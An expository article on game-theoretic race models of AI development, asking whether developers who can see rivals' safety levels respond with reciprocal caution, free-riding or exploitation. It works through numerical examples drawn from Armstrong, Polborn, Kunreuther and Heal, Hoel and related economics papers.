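# Race models in which AI developers can see each other's safety levels

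## What is being modelled when developers can see each other's safety?

A race model treats AI development as a mathematical game between developers, either companies or states, that each want to be first to build a very powerful AI system. Precautions slow a developer down, so it has to decide how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. Economists have studied similar races, for patents, since at least 1979. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that the older models lack a shared risk of disaster created by the research itself. This risk gives each developer a stake in how careful its rivals are, as well as in beating them.

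In the standard game, a developer has to guess how careful its rivals will be. If it could see their safety levels, it might take more care itself, relax because others are already dealing with the danger, or notice that a careful rival is slow and overtake it. Which response is most likely depends on the rules of the race and on exactly what the developer can see. Few published models vary the visibility of safety directly.

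### The rules of the basic game

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; 2016 version in *AI and Society*) describes a game that several later papers have adopted and modified. Any number of developers can play. Each developer's capability c is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Capability is how fast the developer could go if it took no precautions. Each developer then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.

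The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. Once a developer has won, the losers' safety levels don't affect these probabilities. The maximum μ determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When μ is large, a developer improves its chance of winning only a little by cutting safety, and when μ is close to 0, the developer that cuts safety most wins.

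A developer gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0 (the developer does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains an enmity of 0.4 as meaning that a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster, so the loser of a safe race gets 0.6. Before anyone knows whether the AI is safe, the expected payoff is s for the winner and (1 − e) × s for every other developer, where s is the probability that the winner's AI is safe.

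In an invented example, the leader has capability 0.8 and the follower 0.5, a gap of 0.3, and enmity is 0.6. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, the leader scores −0.1 and the follower −0.4. Only the order of the scores matters, so the leader wins even though both scores are negative. The chance of disaster is 10%, and the expected payoffs are 0.9 for the leader and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the follower.

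Two of these rules are stronger assumptions than they look. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object to both in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft of the article since published as *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their first objection is that the smallest advantage in score guarantees a win, whereas luck matters a good deal in real technology races. Their second is that only the winner can cause a disaster, although a loser's unsafe system could also do great harm. The second objection matters a lot for free-riding, for reasons explained later.

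### Best responses and the order of play

A developer's best response is the choice that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what its rival does. If the leader in the example stays at 0.9, the follower can overtake by choosing any safety level below 0.6. Choosing a level just below 0.6 gives it an expected payoff of nearly 0.6, compared with 0.36 for losing, so its best response is to overtake. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the follower would have to go below 0.1 to overtake. Its best response is then to let the leader win, because losing gives it an expected payoff of 0.16 and overtaking would give it less than 0.1.

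A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the leader wins ties, safety levels of 0.5 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower, which give both a score of 0.3, are an equilibrium. If the leader takes any more care, it loses to a rival with a safety level of 0.2, and its payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.08. If it takes less, it still wins, but less safely. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by losing and slightly less than 0.2 by overtaking. This is the safest equilibrium, and it agrees with the formula that Bova and colleagues restate for the winner's safety level, the capability gap divided by enmity. It also leaves a 50% chance of disaster, which neither developer wants.

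In simultaneous play, each player chooses without knowing what the other has chosen, even if they choose at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry uses the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns. One may settle its plan months before the other, but the game is still simultaneous if neither knows the other's plan when it decides. In sequential play, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, as in chess.

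Seeing another player's move can change the result of a game only if some player's best response depends on what it sees, as the follower's does in the race. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no player's does. Two suspects each choose whether to confess. In the encyclopedia's version, a suspect whose partner refuses gets 4 by confessing and 3 by refusing, while a suspect whose partner confesses gets 2 by confessing and 0 by refusing. Confessing is better in both cases, so a suspect who watches the other refuse will still confess. The suspect who moves first can foresee this and confesses too.

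In repeated play, the same players meet again and again, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race as a repeated game. In every round, each developer works safely or unsafely, and they split a market in proportion to their speed. If one of two developers works unsafely at twice the other's speed, it takes two-thirds of the market in that round, but it earns nothing if someone finds out. The 2013 game has no rounds, and Fudenberg and Koh class it as static, meaning that each developer decides only once.

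### Safety, capability and commitment

People who call developers in a race "transparent" to one another may mean that each can see the other's safety level, that each can see the other's capability, or that each can rely on the other to stick to what it has chosen. Any of these can hold without the others, so a result about one does not carry over to the rest.

Armstrong and colleagues solved three versions of their game, in which developers know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their surprising finding that information can make the race more dangerous is therefore about knowledge of capability. No developer in any version sees a rival's safety level before choosing its own. A footnote mentions uncertainty about safety levels as one of several possible refinements that they did not make.

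Seeing a rival's safety level makes a difference even when capabilities are public and a developer can work that level out. In a Nash equilibrium each developer's expectation of the other is correct, but the expectation stays fixed if the rival does something else. If a developer quietly takes more care than its rival expects, the rival doesn't know and so can't respond. When safety is visible, the rival can respond to the change, and a developer has to take that response into account when it chooses its safety level.

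Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers might reach the equilibrium in practice by repeatedly cutting safety a little in response to each other's cuts, which seems to require visible safety. With the invented numbers above, both developers could start at full safety. The follower drops just below 0.7 to get in front, the leader trims its own safety slightly to get back in front, and so on until the leader reaches 0.5 and the follower no longer gains by overtaking. For that to happen step by step, each has to notice the other's last cut. The 2013 game leaves out these steps and solves only for the equilibrium.

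In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers observe each other's capability rather than each other's safety. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a full pause to full speed, and each sees how far the other has progressed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls, and the risk of disaster appears when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The model represents caution as slowing down, which reasonably describes a developer holding back a stronger system but poorly describes one that keeps up its pace and quietly drops half its safety testing.

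A commitment, by contrast, is a choice that a developer cannot revise after its rival has seen it. The encyclopedia's example is a landowner who threatens to build a sewage plant beside a neighbour unless the neighbour sells. The neighbour can ignore the threat, since carrying it out would hurt the landowner as well. But if the landowner first signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage that can be cancelled only if the neighbour sells, the neighbour has to take the threat seriously. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, pointed out that economists' models of commitment usually combine two assumptions: that one player moves first, and that the next player sees the move perfectly. He set out to study them separately.

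In the race, the follower's caution changes the leader's behaviour only when it is both visible and irrevocable. Suppose the follower in the running example publicly and irrevocably chooses a safety level of 0.8. The leader can then take full precautions and still win, with a score of −0.2 against −0.3. There is no disaster, and the leader gets 1 and the follower 0.4, each twice its equilibrium payoff. If the follower instead announces 0.8 publicly but can still change its mind, it can wait until the leader has settled on full safety, then drop to just under 0.7, win the race and collect nearly 0.7. A leader that foresees this will not go above 0.5. If the follower binds itself to 0.8 but nobody can see that it has, the leader has no reason to trust it and does not change its own safety level.

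### Three ways to answer a careful rival

Reciprocal caution is when a developer takes more care because it sees a rival taking care. This doesn't require goodwill. In the running example, if the follower raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.5, the leader raises its own from 0.5 to 0.8 because it can still win at that level. Economists call safety levels strategic complements when extra safety by one developer makes extra safety more worthwhile for the other, and strategic substitutes when it makes extra safety less worthwhile.

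Free-riding is when a developer takes less care because a rival's care has already lowered the shared risk. It doesn't occur in the 2013 game because overall safety depends only on the winner's safety level, so a developer that expects to win can't rely on anyone else's precautions. Free-riding appears when Emery and colleagues instead let overall safety depend on a weighted sum of the winner's and the losers' efforts. They compare it to cutting carbon emissions, where each country is tempted to leave the work to the rest.

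A developer exploits a careful rival by setting its own safety level lower in order to overtake it. The follower that responded to a safety level of 0.9 with one just under 0.6 was doing this.

An outside observer may find it hard to tell free-riding from exploitation, because in both cases one developer becomes more careful and its rival becomes less so. Suppose a careful developer raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.9, and its rival, which for simplicity has only two settings, then drops from 0.6 to 0.3. The table gives two invented stories that fit these changes. In the free-riding story, there is no prize for being first, a disaster happens only if both developers' precautions fail, survival is worth 1 to the rival, and the lower setting saves it 0.1. The exploitation story uses the 2013 rules, with the careful developer ahead by 0.55 in capability and an enmity of 0.8.

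| Why the rival drops to 0.3 | Its reasoning while the careful developer is at 0.5 | Its reasoning once the careful developer is at 0.9 | Chance of disaster, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | The higher setting cuts the risk by 15 percentage points, which is worth more than the 0.1 it costs | The higher setting now cuts the risk by only 3 points, which is not worth 0.1 | 20%, then 7% |
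| Exploitation | It loses at either setting, so it gains nothing by cutting | At 0.3 it wins and expects 0.3; at 0.6 it loses and expects 0.18 | 50%, then 70% |

The free-rider's drop in safety cancels only part of the benefit. The risk still falls from 20% to 7%, though it would have fallen to 4% had the free-rider stayed at 0.6. The exploiter's drop means the careful developer's effort leaves it worse off, because the race now goes to a rival with a 70% chance of causing a disaster. The exploiter's expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.3, while the careful developer's falls from 0.5 to 0.06.

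The remedies also differ. If the exploiter stopped minding who won (an enmity of 0), losing safely to the careful developer would be worth 0.9 to it and winning only 0.3, so it would stop trying to win. The free-rider was never trying to win, so this change would not affect it. A subsidy of 0.08 for choosing the higher setting would cut the free-rider's cost to 0.02. That is less than the 0.03 it gains in safety, so it would return to 0.6. The subsidy would not stop the exploiter, which gains 0.12 by dropping to a lower setting.

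## When does one developer's visible caution make a rival more careful?

A developer that sees a careful rival will become more careful itself if, and only if, the rival's safety raises the developer's net gain from extra safety. That gain is the sum of a shared-risk part and a race part. The shared-risk part is usually positive, because extra safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would harm the developer along with everyone else, but the race part is usually negative, because extra safety sets the developer back in the race.

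### The two-part test

Suppose the chance of avoiding a disaster is 80%. A disaster is worth 0 to a developer, and a world without one is worth 0.5, averaged over winning and losing the race, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. One more step of precaution would raise the chance of avoiding disaster to 84%, but the developer would win less often, which lowers the 0.5 to 0.48. The step is just worth taking, because it raises the expected payoff to 0.84 × 0.48 = 0.4032. The shared-risk part of the change is a gain of 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, and the race part is a loss of 0.84 × 0.02 = 0.0168.

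Now the rival visibly takes more care. The chance of avoiding disaster rises to 90%, and because a careful rival is easier to beat, a safe outcome is worth 0.6 to the developer. If another step of precaution still adds 4 percentage points to that chance and still lowers the value of a safe outcome by 0.02, the net gain from it grows from 0.0032 to 0.0052, so the developer has more reason to take it. But the rival may have slowed down so much that the developer could now take the lead, and the step might then lower that value by 0.03. In that case it would reduce the developer's payoff by 0.0042, and the developer would do better not to take it.

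In symbols, let P be the chance of avoiding disaster and V the value of a safe outcome to the developer, so that its expected payoff is U = PV. The test is whether the gain from its own safety, s₁, rises with the rival's safety, s₂:

∂²U/∂s₁∂s₂ = P₁₂V + P₁V₂ + P₂V₁ + PV₁₂ > 0

A subscript 1 means the rate of change as the developer's own safety rises, and a subscript 2 means the same for the rival's. Each term is one effect of the rival's caution. That caution may change how much the developer's own precautions reduce the risk (P₁₂V). It may improve the developer's chance of winning, which is a reason for more care because a safe outcome becomes more valuable (P₁V₂). It makes everyone more likely to survive to enjoy the prize, which is a reason for less care because the prize becomes more worth competing for (P₂V₁). And it may change how much being careful lowers the developer's chance of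 winning (PV₁₂).

The economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer applied the same kind of test to ordinary markets in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), the working paper behind their 1985 article. They asked whether more aggressive play by one firm raises a competitor's gain from being slightly more aggressive itself (strategic complements) or lowers it (strategic substitutes). Either can arise whether firms compete on price or on quantity, depending on how demand behaves. Modelers therefore have to write down the developers' payoffs to tell whether safety is a complement or a substitute.

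The test is also about how much a developer gains from extra safety, which is easy to confuse with how well off it is. A rival's caution can greatly reduce the risk a developer faces and still leave it with less reason to be careful.

In some models, only the race part determines how a developer responds to a rival's caution. In the 2013 game of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader matches a more careful follower only because it can do so and still win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a winner-takes-all race in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between moving and waiting. A player that expects the same catastrophe whoever moves first has nothing to gain by holding back, however terrible the catastrophe is.

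Both parts probably matter in practice, but estimates of their weight depend heavily on the model. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing labs with labs under a common rule on research, and calculates how much of the difference in catastrophe risk comes from the contest for leadership. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest first eliminates more than 90% of the difference, but the contest's share falls to 65% when Gan averages over both orders of removal. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the figures are 69% and 44%. The order matters because the contest and the shared hazard interact, as they do in the formula above. The calibration is illustrative, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

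### How separate precautions combine

The term P₁₂ depends on how the developers' separate safety levels combine into one shared risk. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for how individual contributions combine into a public good, which everyone enjoys whoever provides it. The total may be the sum of the contributions, the smallest one (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a city's defences, which may depend on the total effort of the wall's builders, on the height of the wall's lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest.

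A fourth rule applies to a race in which each developer's system could independently cause a disaster. Everyone is safe only if every system is safe, so the chance of avoiding disaster is the product of each system's chance of being safe.

The table compares the four rules using invented numbers. In every row, a developer raises its own safety level from 0.4 to 0.6, and the last two columns show how much this raises the chance of avoiding disaster. For the sum rule, the chance of disaster is the square of 1 minus the average safety level, so precautions have diminishing returns. For the other rules, the chance of avoiding disaster is the smaller level, the larger level or the product of the two.

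| Rule | What it might describe | Gain if the rival is at 0.2 | Gain if the rival is at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Both developers add to a common stock of safety research | 13 points | 7 points |
| Best shot | One developer's solution protects everyone | 20 points | 0 |
| Weakest link | The least restrained system decides whether there is a disaster | 0 | 20 points |
| Product | Either developer's system can cause the disaster independently | 4 points | 16 points |

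A careful rival makes the developer's precautions less useful under the first two rules and more useful under the last two. Under the sum rule, the rival's safety matters only because of diminishing returns. Without them, the gain would be 10 points in both columns, and the rival's safety would make no difference to the shared-risk part. The next section covers how far a developer then leaves the work to its rival.

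The answer depends heavily on whether one developer's failure is enough to cause a disaster. If a disaster requires both developers' precautions to fail, as in the earlier free-riding story, the two figures for the product rule swap, and the developer's extra care is worth 16 points beside a careless rival and only 4 beside a careful one. So two people can agree about how careful each developer is but disagree about whether one will match the other's care, because they disagree about how disasters happen.

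Under the weakest-link rule, Varian finds that a player matches the other's effort up to a cap, which is the effort it would choose if its own effort alone decided the outcome. If one developer's cap is 0.7 and the other's is 0.5, any shared safety level between 0 and 0.5 is an equilibrium. Both prefer 0.5 to anything lower, but if each expects the other to choose 0.1, both will choose 0.1. Because players match decreases as well as increases below the cap, seeing a rival become less careful can make a developer less careful too.

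People generally provide too little of a public good when they contribute voluntarily, but Hirshleifer showed that this shortfall tends to be smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and larger under the best-shot rule. He thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Unlike the developers in race models, however, his players are not competing to win a race.

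### Airlines and the product rule

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives a simple case of the product rule. Two airlines each decide whether to screen their own passengers' checked bags. Screening costs 95, and a bomb would cost an airline 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of a bomb from its own passengers' bags. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 20% chance of a bomb in a bag transferred from it.

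If the other airline screens, screening removes an expected loss of 100 and is worth its cost of 95. If the other doesn't, screening removes an expected loss of only 80, because one time in five a bomb transferred from the other airline would have done the damage anyway. Each airline therefore screens if it expects the other to, and otherwise doesn't. Both airlines screening and neither screening are both equilibria, but each airline loses 280 on average if neither screens and 95 if both do. Airlines aren't racing in this model, but a developer that expected to lose 95 in the race by taking precautions would face the same choice.

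Here, one airline's visible investment is enough to change the other's decision. *Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) describes this as a case of "increasing differences". For yes-or-no choices, this means that a player gains more from switching to the careful option when another player has already switched. Heal and Kunreuther call a group of players a tipping set if, once the whole group has switched, everyone else's best response is to switch too.

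With more airlines, the size of the tipping set, the group that must invest before the rest will follow, depends on the cost of screening. The 2002 model implies that if ten airlines share the same risks and screening costs 95, seven must invest before the other three gain by following. If screening costs 85, two are enough. If the race penalty for caution is small, a few careful developers may thus be enough for the rest to follow, but a slightly larger penalty can leave them without followers.

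### A product case with adjustable safety

Developers usually have more than two settings, so consider an invented example in which safety varies continuously. Two developers choose safety levels between 0 and 0.5, and each avoids causing a disaster with probability 0.5 plus its safety level. Survival is worth 0.3 to each of them. Precautions cost a developer half the square of its own safety level, which stands for what it gives up in the race. The first developer's payoff is

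0.3(0.5 + s₁)(0.5 + s₂) − s₁²/2

When a developer slightly raises its safety level, s₁, it gains 0.3(0.5 + s₂) per unit of added safety from the lower shared risk, where s₂ is its rival's safety level, and loses s₁ per unit in the race. Its best response is the level at which the gain equals the loss, s₁ = 0.3(0.5 + s₂). The developer chooses 0.15 if the rival takes no precautions and 0.3 if the rival takes full precautions (s₂ = 0.5). It adds 0.3 points of safety for every point the rival adds.

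The second developer reasons the same way, and each is responding best to the other when both choose a safety level of about 0.214. The chance that neither causes a disaster is then 0.714 × 0.714, or about 51%. Suppose the second developer now raises its safety level to 0.4 for its own reasons. If the first developer cannot see this, it stays at 0.214 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 64%. If it can see the change, it moves up to 0.27 and the chance rises to about 69%, so visibility adds 5 percentage points.

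Even when each developer's caution makes the other more careful, both may still take too little. If both took full precautions, there would be no disaster and each would get a payoff of 0.175, but in the equilibrium each gets only 0.13. This happens because each developer bears all the downsides of its own precautions and ignores their benefit to the other.

The race part can also reverse the result. Suppose that precautions reduce a developer's payoff more when its rival is careful, because a slow rival gives it a better chance to take the lead. If we subtract 0.4 × s₁ × s₂ from each developer's payoff to represent this, the first developer's best response becomes 0.15 − 0.1s₂. The shared-risk part still favours matching as strongly as before, but each developer now takes less care when it sees the other taking more. The equilibrium safety level falls to about 0.136 and the chance of survival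 to about 40%. Knowing that either developer could cause the disaster independently is therefore not enough to predict that one's caution will make the other more careful.

### Polborn's model: a weakest link inside a contest

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models a race with a weakest-link risk. Each developer chooses a level x, which is higher the fewer restraints it places on its technology. For AI, x measures how much the system is allowed to do independently. A higher x means a stronger technology but less caution. A catastrophe occurs if any developer's x reaches an unknown threshold, so the risk depends only on the highest x.

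If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize. A developer's chance of winning is its xᵅ divided by the total of everyone's xᵅ, where x is a developer's strength and α is how much differences in strength affect the outcome. With two developers, one that is 10% stronger wins about 57% of the time when α is 3 and about 95% of the time when α is 30. Winning is worth π, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone. If π is 0.1, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.

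Polborn takes an example from the Manhattan Project, where physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. π would be 0 for someone who really held that view, but Compton later accepted a small risk and the project went ahead.

Polborn first shows that all developers choose the same x in any pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises). A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival weakens itself without making anyone safer, because that rival determines the risk. So it relaxes its restraints until it matches that rival. The result holds even if the developers value the prize very differently.

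The most reckless developer, the one with the highest π, also determines which shared levels can last. At any shared level, no developer gains by becoming more careful alone, so the level lasts if none gains by becoming less careful. The developer that values the prize most has the strongest incentive to become less careful, so if it has no reason to change, neither do the others. Replacing the others with more cautious developers would therefore not change which shared levels can last. The worst case, in which nobody shows any restraint, is always an equilibrium too, since nobody can reduce the risk alone.

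For a shared level to last, it must at least survive small cuts in restraint by the most reckless developer. With N developers, Polborn's condition is

(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε

where π is the most reckless developer's prize and ε is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when x rises by 1%. If a 1% rise in x lowers the chance of survival from 60% to 58.8%, which is a fall of 2%, then ε is 2. The left side reflects what a small cut gains in the race, and the right side what it costs through the shared risk. This is the two-part test again, applied to the question of whether a developer will stay at a shared level.

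To get numbers, Polborn assumes that the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to x. Then ε equals R/(1 − R), where R is the chance of catastrophe, and the two sides of the condition are equal in the safest equilibrium. With two developers, a prize of 0.1 and a responsiveness of 3, the left side is 0.25 × 0.3/1.05, or about 0.071, so the chance of catastrophe is about 6.7%. Raising the responsiveness to 30 raises the left side to about 0.714 and the chance to about 42%.

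These two developers fear catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win, yet they still run a 42% risk of it in their safest equilibrium. They gain nothing from taking this risk, because each has an even chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, the same as if both were equally strict. Inherently safer technology doesn't reduce the risk either, because the developers relax their restraints until the risk is the same as before.

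The exact equality depends on assuming that loosening restraints has no direct cost. Polborn notes that if developers also had to pay for a stronger technology, those with little interest in the prize might stay more careful than the rest, and a very responsive contest would no longer guarantee maximum recklessness.

### Why matching stops at a floor

Developers in Polborn's model choose simultaneously, but his payoffs show how one would respond if it could see its rival's restraint. Suppose there are two developers, responsiveness is 3, and both are running a 10% risk when one tightens its restraints to the 8% level. The other's best response is to move to exactly 8% too. Staying at 10% would make it stronger than its rival and more likely to win, but that advantage would not justify the extra risk, which it alone would now be creating.

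If the first developer instead cuts its risk to 4%, the other follows only part of the way, to about 5.4%. The first then does best by raising its risk to about 6.3%, and if they keep responding to each other, both risks rise towards 6.7%. This is the floor, the lowest risk the two can share without either wanting to be less careful. Each developer matches the other's risk exactly when that risk is above the floor, but prefers a slightly higher risk than the other's when it is below.

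The floor exists because taking slightly more risk improves a developer's chance of winning more when both developers are careful. If both are at 2% risk and one moves to 3%, its technology becomes 50% stronger and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 77%. If both are at 40% and one moves to 41%, its technology becomes only 2.5% stronger and its chance rises to about 52%. Both moves add one percentage point of risk, but only the first is worth it for a prize of 0.1. Very careful developers are therefore the most tempted to cut corners. The risk level below which this temptation starts depends on the contest. When the responsiveness is 30, exact matching stops at 42%.

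Varian's model similarly limits how far matching can go, but its cap comes from the cost of effort, while Polborn's floor comes from the race. Seeing each other's safety levels could help developers avoid the needlessly reckless equilibria above the floor, though that possibility belongs under public commitment. To keep risk below the floor, they would need something the single-round game lacks, such as the prospect of a later response, which sustains the firms' pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

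### More than two developers

Polborn claims that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two developers. A single developer has nobody to beat and would choose complete safety. A second developer creates competition, but each additional rival makes it less likely that a small cut in restraint will decide who wins. The harm a catastrophe does to the developer itself stays the same, so each developer has less reason to cut restraint. With a prize of 0.1 and a responsiveness of 3, adding a third developer lowers the risk from 6.7% to 6.1%.

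The claim assumes that π is at most 1 for the most reckless developer. At exactly 1, a developer is indifferent between surviving without the prize and a 50-50 gamble between the prize and a catastrophe, and Polborn thinks almost anyone would refuse that gamble. Above 1, the ranking can reverse. A developer with two rivals expects to win less often than one with a single rival, so if the prize is very large, it loses noticeably less in a catastrophe. With a prize of 2 and a responsiveness of 3, the risk is about 43% with two developers and 44% with three.

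The proof also has a gap because it considers only small cuts in restraint. When a developer has several rivals, a large cut may benefit it even though a small one does not. With three developers, a prize of 0.1 and a responsiveness of 30, the formula gives a risk of 39.2%, but any developer could then gain by jumping to a risk of 41%. Allowing cuts of any size raises the safest equilibrium to about 40.5%. That is still below the 41.7% for two developers, so the ranking holds in this case, but the reduction in risk is about half what the formula gives.

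A bigger worry is that the third developer might be more reckless than anyone already in the race. Polborn excludes this possibility by holding the most reckless developer's prize fixed as the number of developers grows. If the third developer valued the prize at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the risk at a responsiveness of 3 would rise from 6.7% to 11.1%. Varian reaches a similar conclusion in a model without a race. When costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because the player with the highest cost determines the outcome and a larger group is likely to include someone with a higher cost.

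Polborn's "two is worst" result is best read as applying to one kind of contest, because models with different rules contradict it. In Gan's model, more labs make each lab race harder. Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In that model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk.

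A third developer can stop visible caution from spreading. Suppose three developers in Polborn's model are each running a 10% risk, again with a prize of 0.1 and a responsiveness of 3, and one visibly tightens to 8%. A single rival would have followed, but neither of these two does, because each sees the other still at 10%, and following would weaken it without lowering the risk. Under the weakest-link rule, a developer has a reason to match a careful rival only if every other rival is careful too. Under the product rule, each developer's caution helps a little whatever the rest do, which is why seven careful airlines out of ten could lead the remaining three to take care as well.

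## When does a rival free-ride on another developer's caution?

Under the sum rule, a rival's precautions make a developer's own less useful, so the developer is tempted to free-ride. How much it cuts its own precautions depends on how quickly the benefit of extra safety falls and the cost rises.

### An additive example

Take an invented example in which two developers choose safety levels s₁ and s₂, and only the total, S = s₁ + s₂, affects the shared risk. The chance of avoiding disaster is 50% without precautions, and precautions add S − S²/2 to it, for totals up to 1. Survival is worth 1 to each developer, and each pays half the square of its own safety level. The first developer's payoff is

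0.5 + S − S²/2 − s₁²/2

When the first developer raises its safety level slightly, it gains 1 − S per unit, where S = s₁ + s₂, and loses s₁. Its best response is to set these equal, which gives s₁ = (1 − s₂)/2. It therefore chooses 0.5 if its rival does nothing, and less as its rival's safety level rises. If both developers choose at the same time, each chooses 1/3, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 94.4%.

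Suppose the second developer raises its safety level to 0.5 for reasons of its own. If the first cannot see this, it stays at 1/3 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 98.6%. If it can see the change, it drops to 0.25 and the chance rises only to 96.9%. Visibility therefore lowers the chance by 1.7 percentage points here, whereas it added 5 in the earlier product example. When the change is visible, the free-rider's payoff rises from 0.889 to 0.938, and the careful developer's falls from 0.889 to 0.844.

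As in the product example, the two developers take too little care even before either reacts to the other. Each chooses 1/3, though both would be better off if each chose 0.4. People often call this shortfall free-riding too, but it differs from the drop to 0.25 because it occurs even when neither developer can see the other's safety level.

Rivals' combined drop in care grows with the number of developers. With five developers and the same payoffs, the other four together cancel four-fifths of any extra care that one takes, compared with half when there is a single rival. All of this applies to developers that choose simultaneously or adjust to a rival's change. A developer that can bind itself first faces a different problem, discussed under public commitment.

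### Which precautions add up

The example fits safety work that a rival can use. The clearest case is published alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If one developer publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, the others can adopt it and have less reason to look for their own. Common defences also fit, because repairs to widely used software or better surveillance for new diseases protect everyone, whichever developer's system an attacker misuses. Even in published research, developers' efforts don't always add together, since two teams that find the same method have produced only one. That case is closer to the best-shot rule, under which free-riding is more extreme.

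Containment, by contrast, restrains only a developer's own system. It includes running the system in a sealed environment, limiting what it can reach, and guarding its files against theft. Holding back a dangerous release doesn't restrain anyone else's system either. These precautions follow the product or weakest-link rule, so a rival that sees them can't rely on them in place of its own.

Research that a developer keeps private belongs with containment, and much real safety work probably lies between the two kinds. If only a fifth of the rival's work in the example is useful to the first developer, and we ignore the danger from the rival's own system, the first developer's best response is (1 − 0.2s₂)/2. A rival at 0.5 then brings the first developer down to 0.45 instead of 0.25. A developer could also do less alignment research because its rival publishes so much while tightening its containment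 because its rival's is good, and a single safety level would hide these opposite responses.

### Unilateral cuts in pollution

Environmental economists worked out the additive case before anyone applied it to AI. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied a country that cuts a global pollutant by more than its own interest requires. Every country benefits from the total cut but pays only for its own. In the model, all countries choose their cuts at the same time, and the others know that the leading country places an extra value on the total cut. They cut less than they otherwise would, but the total cut still rises.

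Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model with a formula for the size of the response. For each unit that other countries add, a country changes its own cut by

B″/(C″ − B″)

where B″ (a negative number) measures how fast the benefit of further cuts declines and C″ how fast their cost rises. The result always lies between −1 and 0, so a single rival never cancels the whole effort. In the additive example B″ is −1 and C″ is 1, which gives the response of −1/2. If costs rise steeply, a country barely responds. If each further cut costs almost the same as the last, it cancels nearly everything. A developer that can easily move staff and computing power from safety work to capability work is probably nearer to this second case.

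Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, assign numbers to the model for a laboratory experiment with five countries. When the leading country raises its cut from 30 to 40, in theory each of the other four lowers its cut from 47 to 46, so the total rises from 218 to 224. Free-riding cancels four of the ten extra units. Each follower earns about 5% more than before, while the leader earns about 9% less, not counting the extra value it places on the total cut.

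Hoel's result reverses if the countries negotiate afterwards. Sturm and Weimann explain that a country that has already made large cuts has a weaker bargaining position, and that total cuts after negotiations are smaller than if it had made no early cuts. A developer that expects talks on a common safety standard might worry about the same effect.

Hoel deliberately left out the possibility that others would follow a good example, but Brandt gives one reason why they might. Suppose the costs of cutting emissions are similar across countries, and one country has privately learned that they are low. If it makes a large cut, the others have convincing evidence of the low costs and cut more too. In the same way, a developer that takes strong precautions and remains competitive could show its rivals that precautions cost less than they feared. Brandt also warns that the country most likely to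 go first is the one that expects the strongest response from the others, so it has probably overestimated that response.

### Waiting for a rival to find out

A developer can also free-ride when a rival takes a risk, by learning from the result. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers that each decide whether to release a new system now or later. Either system may be unsafe, and the two may share faults. A developer that waits can test its system privately. The test never flags a safe system, but it catches only some unsafe ones. Releasing a system shows everyone for certain whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, its developer withdraws it and pays for part of the harm.

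A developer that releases a safe system first keeps most of the market when its rival arrives. But a developer can learn from its rival's release if it waits, and it learns more when the two systems are more alike.

The table applies their formulas to two invented cases. In both, the systems have exactly the same faults and a 60% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 1 in each period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its developer 1.

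| | Small early advantage, weaker test | Large early advantage, better test |
|---|---|---|
| Early developer's market share once its rival arrives | 60% | 95% |
| Chance that the test catches an unsafe system | 80% | 95% |
| Payoff to each if both release early | 0.10 | 0.10 |
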